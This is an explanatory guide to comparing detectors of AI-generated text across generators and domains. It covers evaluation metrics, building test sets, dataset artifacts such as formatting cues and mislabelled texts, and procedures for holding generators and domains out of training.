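# How to compare AI-generated text detectors across many generators and domains

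## Detectors, generators, domains and the table of results

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that gives a text a numerical score, which is higher when the text is more likely to have been written by a language model. Teachers, editors and publishers use detectors to decide which texts deserve a second look, and mistakes can harm people. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a writing sample that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, sent to a prospective client. Several detectors flagged it as machine-written, although McGraw says she wrote every word. The client hired someone else but said the reasons were experience and fit.

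Many detectors are claimed to be at least 99% accurate. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of machine-generated text, pointed out that few of these claims rest on shared test data. An accuracy figure holds only for the language models and kinds of writing in the test. The same detector can be almost perfect on one model's news articles and close to chance on another model's biomedical text. People who compare detectors therefore report the results in a table with one cell for each combination of language model and kind of writing.

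### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a verdict, the user picks a threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. Many detectors return scores between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities but need not behave like them, so a 0.5 from one detector can't be compared directly with a 0.5 from another. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the threshold that best separated human from machine texts for each of four detectors in six genres. For an open classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, the best threshold was above 0.96 in every genre. For the commercial service Pangram, it ranged from 0.0021 on restaurant reviews to 1.0000 on novels. Pangram made so few errors that many other thresholds would have worked nearly as well, so this range overstates how much its threshold needs to change between genres.

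Once there is a threshold, every text falls into one of four boxes.

| | Score above the threshold | Score at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text | true positive | false negative |
| Human text | false positive | true negative |

The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Some studies report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate.

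The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. One of them, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of 495 human passages as AI-generated, a false positive rate of 3.8%. It correctly flagged 244 of 297 passages in which a language model had imitated a particular author's style, a true positive rate of 82%.

Each rate concerns only one class of text, so neither depends on the ratio of machine texts to human ones. But that ratio matters to anyone acting on the verdicts. Prevalence, the share of machine-written texts in the test set, is 297 out of 792 here, or 37.5%. At that prevalence, 244 of Originality.ai's flags are right and 19 are wrong. If an editor used the same detector, with the same two rates, on 1,000 submissions of which only 50 were machine-written, it would flag about 41 of the machine texts and about 36 of the human ones.

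Because the two rates change with the threshold, many studies also report the AUC (also written AUROC), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Kinds of detector

Zero-shot detectors need no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. They exploit the way a language model works: given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The detector runs the finished text through a scoring model, often a small open model rather than the one under suspicion, and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. The simplest score is the average log-probability over the text's n tokens:

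s(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Language models tend to pick likely words, so machine text tends to get higher probabilities. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that includes 36 text detectors, describes several refinements. DetectGPT makes small changes to the passage and measures how far its probability falls, on the theory that machine text sits near a local peak in probability and so falls further. Fast-DetectGPT estimates the same quantity without making the changes. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity (how poorly a model predicts it) under two different models.

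Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but a high detector score is supposed to mean the same thing, so the sign of a perplexity score needs checking. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports that perplexity ran opposite to the expected direction and gave an AUC of about 0.91 once reversed. Human writing can also be predictable. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to that model. That may be why one detector rated a passage that Janelle Shane wrote for her 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

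Trained classifiers learn to separate human from machine text using examples of known authorship. The developer adds a two-class output to a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa and trains the whole network on these examples. The score is the probability the network assigns to the machine class. Baidya and colleagues trained five models this way. Every AUC was at least 0.994 on new texts from the same collection, but all five models did worse on a different collection.

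Another approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for its opinion. Researchers long dismissed this, and Baidya and colleagues still found it well behind trained classifiers, although they tried only fairly small or old models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran the test again with current ones. Their prompt asks for the telling features of the text, with quotations, and then for an estimate of AI's share of the prose from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97%, and flagged none. (One of the study's authors works at Pangram's maker, which if anything makes the near-tie more believable.)

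Commercial services differ from other detectors mainly in that customers cannot inspect the model. They submit a text and get back a score or a verdict. According to Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text. Vendors can update their products without notice, so a result applies only to the version tested on a particular date. In the tests by Jabarian and Imas, the three commercial services flagged at most 2.4% of human texts in any genre, whereas the open RoBERTa classifier flagged between 31% and 78%. But that classifier's developers had trained it on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The result is therefore weak evidence against open classifiers in general, but fairly good evidence that a detector's accuracy depends on which model's writing it was trained on.

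### One cell for each pair

The generator is the language model that wrote the machine texts. The domain is the kind of writing, such as news, essays or reviews. Each pair of one generator and one domain gets one cell of the results table.

The generator and the domain each have a large effect on detection. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, Dugan and colleagues found that the version of GPTZero available at the time caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts but 24.8% of those by MPT-30B, an open model without chat training. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open detectors on texts by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. Rank, a zero-shot detector that uses each token's rank in the scoring model's predictions, had the highest AUC of any detector on scientific abstracts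 (0.876), but its AUC on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops was 0.511. Some domains seem to be easier for most detectors. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, legal texts had the highest median AUC in all eight comparisons of detector type and writing process.

A full table is needed because the effects of generator and domain combine in ways that separate lists of results by generator and by domain don't reveal. Ebrahimi and colleagues give AUCs for three generators in three domains, and the results for two of their detectors, RADAR (a trained classifier) and Fast-DetectGPT, illustrate this.

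| Generator | Detector | News | Creative writing | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | RADAR | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.737 |
| ChatGPT | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4 | RADAR | 0.993 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4 | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.905 | 0.961 | 0.690 |
| Claude 3 | RADAR | 0.995 | 0.944 | 0.522 |
| Claude 3 | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.994 | 0.978 | 0.904 |

RADAR performs close to chance on biomedical text by Claude 3. It averages 0.820 for Claude 3 across the three domains and 0.687 for biomedical text across the three generators, so a reader who saw only these averages would expect it to do poorly on this text, but not that poorly. Fast-DetectGPT gets its best biomedical result on the same text, so the text is not hard for every detector. On biomedical text by GPT-4, RADAR does better than Fast-DetectGPT.

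The generators here are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's style-imitation test, scientific writing was the hardest genre for Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, but the hardest generator differed. Pangram and GPTZero did worst on scientific writing by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Originality.ai did worst on scientific writing by GPT-5.5. Originality.ai also missed a third of GPT-5.5's blog posts, while Pangram missed none.

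A complete table also lets the reader separate the effect of the generator from that of the domain. The two collections that Baidya and colleagues used differ in both generator (ChatGPT in one, Mistral-7B in the other) and mix of subjects, so the drop between them could come from either. *C-ReD* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, avoids this problem by including texts from all nine of its generators in each of its five domains, which covers all 45 pairs.

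Human texts have a domain but no generator, so a false positive rate at a fixed threshold applies to a whole domain. Jabarian and Imas report false positive rates by genre alone and false negative rates by genre and model. Computing an AUC requires both human and AI-generated texts, so each cell combines one generator's texts with human texts from the same domain.

### What a reader can ask of the table

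People bring three different questions to such a table, and often take the answer to one for the answer to another.

The narrowest question is how well the detector does on the generator-domain pairs tested. Each cell in the table gives the result for one pair, but the sampling error can be large. Epoch AI had 33 machine texts in each cell, so a single text changes the result by three percentage points. Pangram missed 16 of 33 texts (48%) in its worst cell, and that figure could easily have been ten points higher or lower with a different 33. More texts per cell would reduce this error.

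A school or a magazine usually wants to know how well a detector would do on new pairs of generator and domain, such as next year's model or a kind of writing nobody has tested. This is harder to estimate, and adding more texts to each cell of the table helps very little. The estimate depends mainly on how many generators and domains there are, how varied they are, and whether the detector's developers had already used them. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) tested seven detectors on datasets and language models that had not been used to train or test any of them before. In some settings, a detector held to a 1% false positive rate caught none of the machine-generated texts.

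Whether the detector beats a rival depends on the differences between their results, which can be small and steady even where the results themselves vary widely from cell to cell. It also depends on the measure. Of the 14 detectors that Zhao and colleagues compared, DetectGPT ranked first by AUC and last by F1, which depends on the threshold. Overall rank can also mislead. In the benchmark of *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a detector that ranked 13th overall had a perfect AUC on finance texts, and many of the gaps among the detectors ranked 7th to 11th were too small to be statistically significant. Finally, a claim that one detector beats another can be about the tested pairs or about new ones, where the result may differ.

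### Two invented detectors

Detectors A and B, generators G1 to G4 and all the numbers below are invented. Both detectors scored the same texts for each of the twelve combinations of four generators and three domains. Each cell in the table gives an AUC computed from 500 human and 500 machine texts.

| Generator | News, A | News, B | Essays, A | Essays, B | Reviews, A | Reviews, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
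| G1 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| G2 | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.915 | 0.907 |
| G3 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.869 |
| G4 | 0.880 | 0.820 | 0.862 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.735 |

Both detectors perform best on news and worst on reviews, whichever model wrote the texts, and both do worse with each step from G1 to G4. Subtracting B's AUC from A's in each cell makes the detectors easier to compare.

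| Generator | News | Essays | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | +0.004 | +0.009 | +0.006 |
| G2 | +0.012 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
| G3 | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| G4 | +0.060 | +0.075 | +0.090 |

A has the higher AUC in ten of the twelve cells, and B leads in the other two, G3's news and essays. A significance test is needed to tell whether A's advantage is more than chance. The ten cells are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because three of them share G4 and three more share G1.

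The sizes of A's leads are more informative than the number of cells in which it leads. A's smallest lead on G4 is 0.060, four times its largest lead on any other generator. Without G4, A would still lead in seven of nine cells, but by at most 0.015. Someone who expects a lot of text from G4 or similar models therefore has a good reason to prefer A. For anyone else, the choice depends largely on whether G4 is typical of future models, which is hard to judge from a single generator.

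## Assembling test texts for every generator and domain

A difference between two cells of the results table should come from the generator or the domain, but it can also come from how the texts were collected, for instance if one cell has shorter machine-generated texts than another. Most of the work in a fair comparison is preventing differences caused by collection, and nearly all of that work happens before anyone runs a detector.

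### Generators and domains

The natural generators to test are the ones whose texts the detector's users will meet, and these change quickly. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same scientific abstracts. The versions came out between June 2023 and August 2026. Version 3.3.2 of Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23. But newer versions were not harder in general: the rank correlation between release date and miss rate was 0.25 and not statistically significant. A test on last year's models is therefore a poor guide to this year's, and so is a test on the single latest release. (How many generators a comparison needs depends on how alike they are, a matter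 for a later section.)

Detector performance can vary more across generators than across almost any other test condition. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran nine detectors on texts from RAID. Binoculars had an AUC of 1.000 on its best generator, ChatGPT, and 0.430 on its worst, MPT-30B, so an AUC means very little without a list of the generators tested.

The list should give exact version names and query dates, since vendors withdraw models. Dugan and colleagues generated RAID's GPT-3 texts in November 2023, and by January 2024 OpenAI no longer offered the model. Their paper also names the version inconsistently, as text-davinci-002 in a table and text-davinci-003 in the text.

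Domains should also match the intended use, and broad labels can hide large differences in detection rates. Nakajima and Mizuno took all their abstracts from one journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), yet Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. A single column for "scientific abstracts" would average these rates together.

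### Human texts and their dates

Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was very likely written by a human. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) uses Amazon reviews from 2018 and a copy of Wikipedia from January 2020. But language models have probably trained on such text. A zero-shot detector may mistake it for AI-generated text because it is so predictable, and a generator given only the title may reproduce parts of the original.

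To rule out memorised text, Dugan and colleagues used abstracts from 2023 or later, a restriction they applied to no other domain, but some of those abstracts may have been written with ChatGPT's help. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that language models were used in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. No cutoff date avoids both memorised and AI-assisted text, so a sensible compromise is to build the main table from old texts and check it against a small set of new ones, commissioned from writers whose working methods are known.

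Even an early date doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. When Desai and colleagues pooled 24 existing datasets, they found supposedly human web texts from before 2022 with AI-written summaries attached, as well as machine-translated spam. They excluded these texts when calculating false positive rates. Gemini 4 Carbon had only one false positive among the rest. If ten contaminated texts had been left in and it had correctly flagged them, its false positive rate would have looked about eleven times as high.

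Dates in the texts can also reveal whether a human or an AI wrote them. Of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human texts, 9.5% cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. Desai and colleagues replaced every year with 2026 in 190 documents. This changed at most four verdicts on the prose for each of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. A weaker detector might depend more on dates, and replacing the years takes little effort.

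### Prompts and decoding settings

If the human texts are about football and the machine texts about cooking, a classifier can separate them by topic. Researchers usually prevent this by deriving each prompt from a human text. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues put the human text's title into a template such as "Write a recipe for [dish]". Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce an abstract to its key points and then expand them into a new abstract, using identical prompts for all 23 versions. The second method matches content more closely, but its rewrites keep some of the human author's material, so they belong in a separate table from texts written from a title.

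Decoding settings control how a generator uses its probabilities to pick each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature raises the chance of picking unlikely tokens. Greedy text is usually easier to detect. In Shill and Nandi's results, each detector did best on a greedy setting and worst on a sampled one.

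*How Short Is Too Short?* includes texts generated with both methods. Newer commercial models may not allow this. Nakajima and Mizuno used a temperature of 1.0 throughout because the eight GPT-5-series models they queried accepted no other value. Where the settings can be changed, the vendor's defaults are a good choice for the main table, since most users never change them. Other settings can have separate cells.

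### Length

Generators produce texts of different lengths, and few match the length of the human texts. In RAID, where the prompts don't specify a length, GPT-3's texts average 186 tokens and the human texts average 379. A classifier trained on such data can do well by learning to tell the texts apart by length.

Three methods can reduce length differences between human and machine texts. Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. *C-ReD* puts a length range into the prompt. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims the longer text of each pair to the token count of the shorter. Pairing discards every text without a partner, and models follow length instructions only roughly. Trimming makes the lengths equal but leaves texts that stop mid-sentence, which affects human and machine texts alike.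 It is probably the best of the three for comparing detectors.

Matching text lengths doesn't show how well a detector performs on short texts. Shill and Nandi set thresholds that flagged 1% of full-length human texts and then cut the texts to 50 words. RADAR's true positive rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. Training on length-matched data reduced this to 13.2%, which is still far too high. If users will submit short texts, the test set needs separate cells for them.

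### Texts per cell and empty cells

For a detection rate p measured on n independent texts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At a true rate of 90%, that is 5.2 percentage points with 33 texts, 1.3 with 500 and 0.7 with 2,000. Quadrupling the number of texts from 500 to 2,000 only halves the error, so beyond a few hundred texts per generator and domain pair, it is usually more useful to add another generator or domain. Measuring a low false positive rate requires more human texts, because with only 100, a single false flag changes the rate by a full percentage point.

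The n in this formula counts independent documents, which may be far fewer than the files in a dataset. For example, *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) lists 17,721 student-essay texts for GPT-5.4, but these are nine successive versions of 1,969 essays.

Cells often end up smaller than planned. After length filtering, *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* had 143 pairs left per generator from one dataset and 500 from each of the others. Generators also refuse requests or stop before they finish. Nakajima and Mizuno discarded only 47 of 92,000 rewrites, then used the 3,955 papers for which all 23 rewrites survived. This keeps the same source papers for every generator. Dropping papers this way would be riskier if refusals were common, because models don't refuse topics at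 random.

When a whole cell is missing for one detector, the comparison has to leave it out for the other as well, or the detector with the missing scores may benefit. Suppose the invented detector B had returned no scores for G4's reviews, its worst cell. B's mean AUC over the other eleven cells is 0.905, and A's over all twelve is 0.913, so A would seem to lead by only 0.008. A leads by 0.016 over the same eleven cells and by 0.022 over all twelve.

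### One set of human texts or several

Every cell needs human texts. A shared design compares all generators in a domain with the same human texts, while a separate design uses a different set for each generator. From here on, the invented comparison uses a shared design with 500 human texts per domain, for a total of 1,500 human texts and 6,000 machine texts. A separate design would need 6,000 of each.

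The choice affects whether the cells are independent. Write h₁, …, hₙ for the scores of the human texts, and p_g(h) for the share of generator g's texts that score above h, counting ties as half. Then

AUC_g = (1/n) Σ p_g(hⱼ)

In a shared design the same scores hⱼ enter this sum for every generator. A human text that outscores every machine text contributes zero to all four AUCs in its domain, where an easy one would have contributed 1/500, or 0.002. If chance puts ten such texts into the news set, all four news cells lose 0.02. For two generators g and k whose machine texts are independent samples,

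Cov(AUC_g, AUC_k) = Cov(p_g(H), p_k(H)) / n

where H is the score of a randomly chosen human text. Both p_g and p_k fall as H rises, so this covariance can't be negative, and the AUCs in a column tend to err in the same direction. With separate human sets it is zero. Some dependence may remain even then, if the generators all write about the same titles.

Using the same human texts for every generator is still the better choice for most comparisons. Errors due to the shared texts largely cancel when one generator is compared with another, whereas with separate texts, a gap between generators may only mean that one was paired with easier human texts. Sharing also requires fewer texts known to be human-written, which are scarce. However, the results from the twelve cells are then not independent, and the analysis has to account for that.

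Some datasets repeat the same human texts for each generator. The arXiv part of M4, a benchmark from 2024, nominally has 15,000 human abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that only about 3,000 are distinct, each stored once for each of five generators. These copies did not noticeably inflate detectors' scores, but anyone who treats them as 15,000 independent texts will underestimate the sampling error from the human texts by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

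### RAID and the benchmarks after it

RAID, from 2024, is the best-known example of a fully crossed design. Dugan and colleagues collected 14,971 human texts in eight domains: news, Wikipedia, paper abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. Eleven models, each using two or four decoding settings, then wrote counterparts to every text, producing 509,014 machine texts. Another eleven sets contain altered versions of both the human and machine texts, bringing the total to about 6.3 million. The public leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately.

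The dataset's decoding settings differ between open and closed models. Only the open models offered a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Each open model therefore has four kinds of text (greedy or sampled, with or without the penalty), while each closed model has two. The penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 points. This partly explains why GPTZero detected a much smaller share of MPT-30B's texts than of ChatGPT's, since half of MPT's texts had the penalty and none of ChatGPT's did. But even without the penalty, GPTZero caught only 9.4% of the sampled texts by the three open models without chat training, compared with 74.7% of their greedy texts.

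RAID's newest generators date from 2023, so it can no longer show how well a detector handles current models. *C-HAT-Bench* includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, and Nakajima and Mizuno's set includes models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Muse-Glimmer. Neither includes any Claude models, which Nakajima and Mizuno left out because of Anthropic's requirements. A recent benchmark can still include older generators. *C-ReD* came out in 2026, and its nine generators include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

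### Texts that give themselves away

A test set can cover every generator and domain and still measure the wrong thing if surface features alone separate human from machine text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten sets of scientific texts from six benchmarks. They trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on 27 surface features such as average word length, punctuation rates and line breaks, but not the words themselves. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the human and the machine class) was between 0.833 and 0.997.

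Those figures match or beat the winning scores in two public competitions that used some of the same data. The best system at SemEval-2024 had an accuracy of 97.5%, and the best at COLING-2025 had a macro-F1 of 0.831. The surface classifier scored 0.997 on SemEval's arXiv abstracts and 0.951 on COLING's. The comparison somewhat favors the surface classifier, because it was trained and tested on parts of the same set, while the SemEval entrants also faced unfamiliar domains and generators. Even so, a classifier that ignores every word should not come close to these scores.

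The cause was formatting. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while most of the generators' output came as one long block. Every human abstract in the SemEval set contained a double space, compared with 2.0% of the machine-generated ones. A rule that classifies an abstract as human if it contains a double space is therefore right 99% of the time.

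The most serious problem for comparing detectors is that only some can pick up this cue. A detector first splits the text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while that of DeBERTa, a similar language model, discards them. On M4's arXiv abstracts, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.996 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa 0.687. However, the RoBERTa models trained on the three arXiv sets scored 0.333 on benchmarks without the formatting difference, which is what a classifier gets on balanced data by giving every text the same label. RoBERTa's higher score on M4 is therefore not good evidence that it makes a far better detector. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting before training, the average rose to 0.652.

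In the other seven sets, standardising the formatting hardly changed the surface classifier's score. In the cleanest of them, the main cue was that one class used longer words on average. This is a real difference in style that a detector may fairly use. So a high surface score is a reason to examine a dataset more closely, but not enough on its own to reject it.

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) had raised the concern more generally in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, an earlier survey with some of the same authors. They examined data from seven competitions and eight research papers. One of their measures compares how far human and machine texts move in a language model's internal representation when words are replaced with synonyms, and another does the same when sentences are shuffled. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one check, but they set no pass mark, so "failed"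 is a matter of judgement. Their table of lengths is easier to act on. It shows that M4's human texts are on average twice as long as its machine texts (3,162 against 1,588).

### Altered texts and wrong labels

Many benchmarks also test detectors on altered texts, for example after paraphrasing or changes to spacing. These are useful test conditions, because people's writing passes through grammar checkers and web forms all the time. Most studies, however, alter only the machine texts. Shill and Nandi compared that practice with its alternative. Let S be the detector's score, H and M the original human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after alteration a:

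one-sided AUC = AUC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided AUC = AUC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The one-sided version compares altered machine text with unaltered human text. If an alteration raises the scores of human and machine text alike, the detector seems better at recognising machine text when it is only recognising the alteration. Adding invisible characters to the machine texts alone raised the AUC of a simple log-probability detector from 0.752 to 0.996. In the two-sided version, which alters the human texts too, the AUC was 0.576. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the original human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts.

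Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration on RAID and on DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark with four domains and four generators. The one-sided AUC was higher than the AUC on unaltered text in 39 combinations, significantly so in 31. The two-sided AUC was not significantly higher in any combination and was significantly lower in 93. On DetectRL, two detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human texts.

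These figures do not predict how often real writers will be falsely accused, since few people's texts are full of invisible characters. If an alteration were only ever applied to machine texts, the one-sided AUC would be the right one to report. But usually nobody knows who alters which texts, so a study should report both AUCs and the share of altered human texts that the detector flags.

While preparing the data, Shill and Nandi also found wrong labels in two of DetectRL's ready-made sets. Of the texts labelled human, 336 of 1,008 in an evaluation set and 10,847 of 32,574 in the matching training set are machine-written. Shill and Nandi went back to the source files, where the labels are correct.

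The damage to a comparison is easy to work out. If a third of the "human" texts are machine texts that score like the others, then

measured AUC = ⅔ × true AUC + ⅓ × 0.5

If a third of the texts labelled human were machine-generated, a perfect detector would get an AUC of only 0.833. Two detectors with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would get 0.800 and 0.767, so the gap between them would also shrink by a third. A detector trained on this mislabelled set would learn that a third of human writing is indistinguishable from machine writing.

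### Checks before scoring

The following checks need no detector, and most take minutes.

1. Count the distinct source documents in each cell. Look for exact copies first, ignoring differences in spacing, and then for near-copies.
2. Read about ten texts from every cell, human ones included. Nakajima and Mizuno found 1,957 records with a standard notice about the journal where the abstract should have been. Some of DetectRL's machine texts, mostly from one generator, open with a chatbot's introductory remark.
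3. Test the labels by matching the texts to their source files. Shill and Nandi measured how many three-character sequences each text shared with the original human and machine versions.
4. Compare the lengths of human and machine texts within each cell, using medians as well as means.
5. Convert quotation marks, dashes, spaces, line breaks and markup to one plain form in both classes. Nakajima and Mizuno's conversion changed 46.2% of the rewrites and 17.1% of the human abstracts. Every detector in the comparison should then get the same version.
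6. If the test includes alterations, apply each one to the human texts too.

The last check is a surface-feature baseline, a logistic regression like Voznyuk and Grabovoy's, fitted to each cell before and after step 5. Cross-validation (repeatedly training on most of the texts and testing on the rest) should keep texts from the same source on the same side of each split. The report should list the baseline's AUC beside those of the detectors. If the baseline's AUC drops sharply after the conversion, formatting had been revealing which texts were AI-generated. If it stays high, stylistic differences make the cell easy, and a detector that barely beats the baseline there deserves little credit.

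Evaluators have to run the baseline on each cell separately, because a fault may affect only one generator. In the invented comparison, nearly all of A's advantage comes from G4. If the baseline had an AUC of 0.55 on the other three generators and 0.90 on G4, evaluators would first need to check whether A's tokenizer keeps line breaks and B's discards them.

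## Holding out generators and domains from training

A trained classifier does best on writing like its training data, so if that data included texts by G4, a high AUC on G4 is little evidence that the classifier will detect next year's models. Evaluators therefore hold out a generator or a domain, which means keeping all its texts out of training and then testing on them. The four common procedures leave out different things, so their results aren't interchangeable.

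### Splitting the sources

Every procedure needs three sets of texts. The detector learns from the training set. The evaluator uses the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold, and keeps the test set for the final scores.

As with the surface-feature baseline, a human text and every machine text whose prompt came from it should stay in the same set. If the invented news domain has 2,000 source articles, the evaluator might put 1,200 in training, 300 in validation and 500 in the test set, each with its four machine counterparts. *C-ReD* makes such a split easy because it records the human source and the exact prompt of every machine text.

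### Training and testing on the same pair

1. Pick a pair, such as G1 and news.
2. Train on human news texts and G1's news texts from the training sources.
3. Choose the settings and the threshold on validation texts from the same pair.
4. Test on the pair's test texts, and repeat for every other pair.

Filling the four-by-three table takes twelve detectors, one for each cell. The results show how well this type of detector can perform when its developer knows exactly which generator and domain it will be used on. Developers rarely know this in practice, but these results provide a baseline for the others.

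### Leaving out one generator

1. Pick a generator, such as G4, and remove its texts in every domain from the training and validation sets.
2. Train on the texts by G1, G2 and G3 in all three domains, together with the human training texts.
3. Choose the settings and the threshold on validation texts by humans and the same three generators.
4. Test on G4's texts in each domain against the human test texts from that domain. Repeat for the other generators.

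This takes four detectors, each of which fills a row of three cells. It measures how well a detector handles a new model's writing in familiar domains. The training set also contains other human texts of the same kind as those in the test set. From here on, the AUCs of the invented detectors A and B come from this procedure.

### Leaving out one domain

1. Pick a domain, such as reviews, and remove both its human and its machine texts from the training and validation sets.
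2. Train on the news and essays of humans and all four generators.
3. Choose the settings and the threshold on validation texts from news and essays.
4. Test on each generator's reviews, and repeat for the other domains.

Three detectors are enough, and each provides the results for one column of four cells. These results show how well a detector works on a new kind of writing from models whose text it was trained on.

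Holding out one dataset may not hold out a whole domain. *MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), an English benchmark with texts by 27 models, treats each of its ten datasets of human-written text as a domain. Two of them contain news and two contain stories, so when one news dataset is held out for testing, the detector still trains on the other. Holding out all news would be a harder test, and closer to what most people mean by a new domain.

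### Leaving out both

1. Pick a pair, such as G4 and reviews. Remove everything by G4 and every review, human ones included, from the training and validation sets.
2. Train on the six pairs that remain, which are the news and essays of G1, G2 and G3, with the human texts from those two domains.
3. Choose the settings and the threshold on validation texts from the same six pairs.
4. Test on G4's reviews, and repeat for every other pair.

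This comparison tests twelve detectors in the hardest case, where both the generator and the domain were held out from training.

Removing only G4's reviews would be a much easier test, because the training set would still contain G4's news and essays and the other three generators' reviews. Published descriptions can blur this difference. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its settings as training on everything except one pair, but its appendix shows that the pair's whole domain and whole model family were left out.

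### Counting the runs

| Procedure | Pairs in each training set | Detectors to train | Cells filled by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| One generator left out | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| One domain left out | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Both left out | 6 | 12 | 1 |

All four procedures together take 31 training runs for one detector and 62 for A and B. For g generators and d domains, each detector needs 2gd + g + d runs. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, and repeating each run with five random seeds would bring the total for A and B to 310. An evaluator who can't do that many runs should choose the procedure that matches the intended use. For a school worried about next year's models, the matching procedure is leaving out one generator, which takes four runs per detector.

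The training sets differ in size as well as content, and this can mislead. El Attar and colleagues trained one classifier on texts by OpenAI's models alone and another on texts by six other model families. On new texts by OpenAI's models, the first had a macro-F1 of 0.555 and the second 0.610. It would be odd to conclude that training on OpenAI's texts does harm. The second classifier simply had far more machine texts to learn from, and more varied ones. Using the same number of training texts in every run removes the difference in size. (The training sets also overlap. The runs that leave out G1 and G2 share six of their nine pairs, so their errors are not independent.)

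### Whole model families

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so their writing can be alike. If a detector has trained on eight versions of a model, holding out the ninth is a weak test of how it handles new models. Evaluators should therefore hold out whole families. *MAGE* groups its 27 models into seven families, the largest of which is Meta's OPT, with nine models. If G1 and G2 in the invented table were two versions of one model, evaluators should hold them out together, and the procedure would need three runs instead of four.

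In one experiment, *C-ReD* holds out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each is the only one of the nine models from its developer, so the experiment leaves out two whole families. Detectors trained on the other seven models did much better on these two than before training, though slightly worse than on the models in the training set. Holding out GPT-4o would have been a weaker test, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same developer, would have stayed in the training set.

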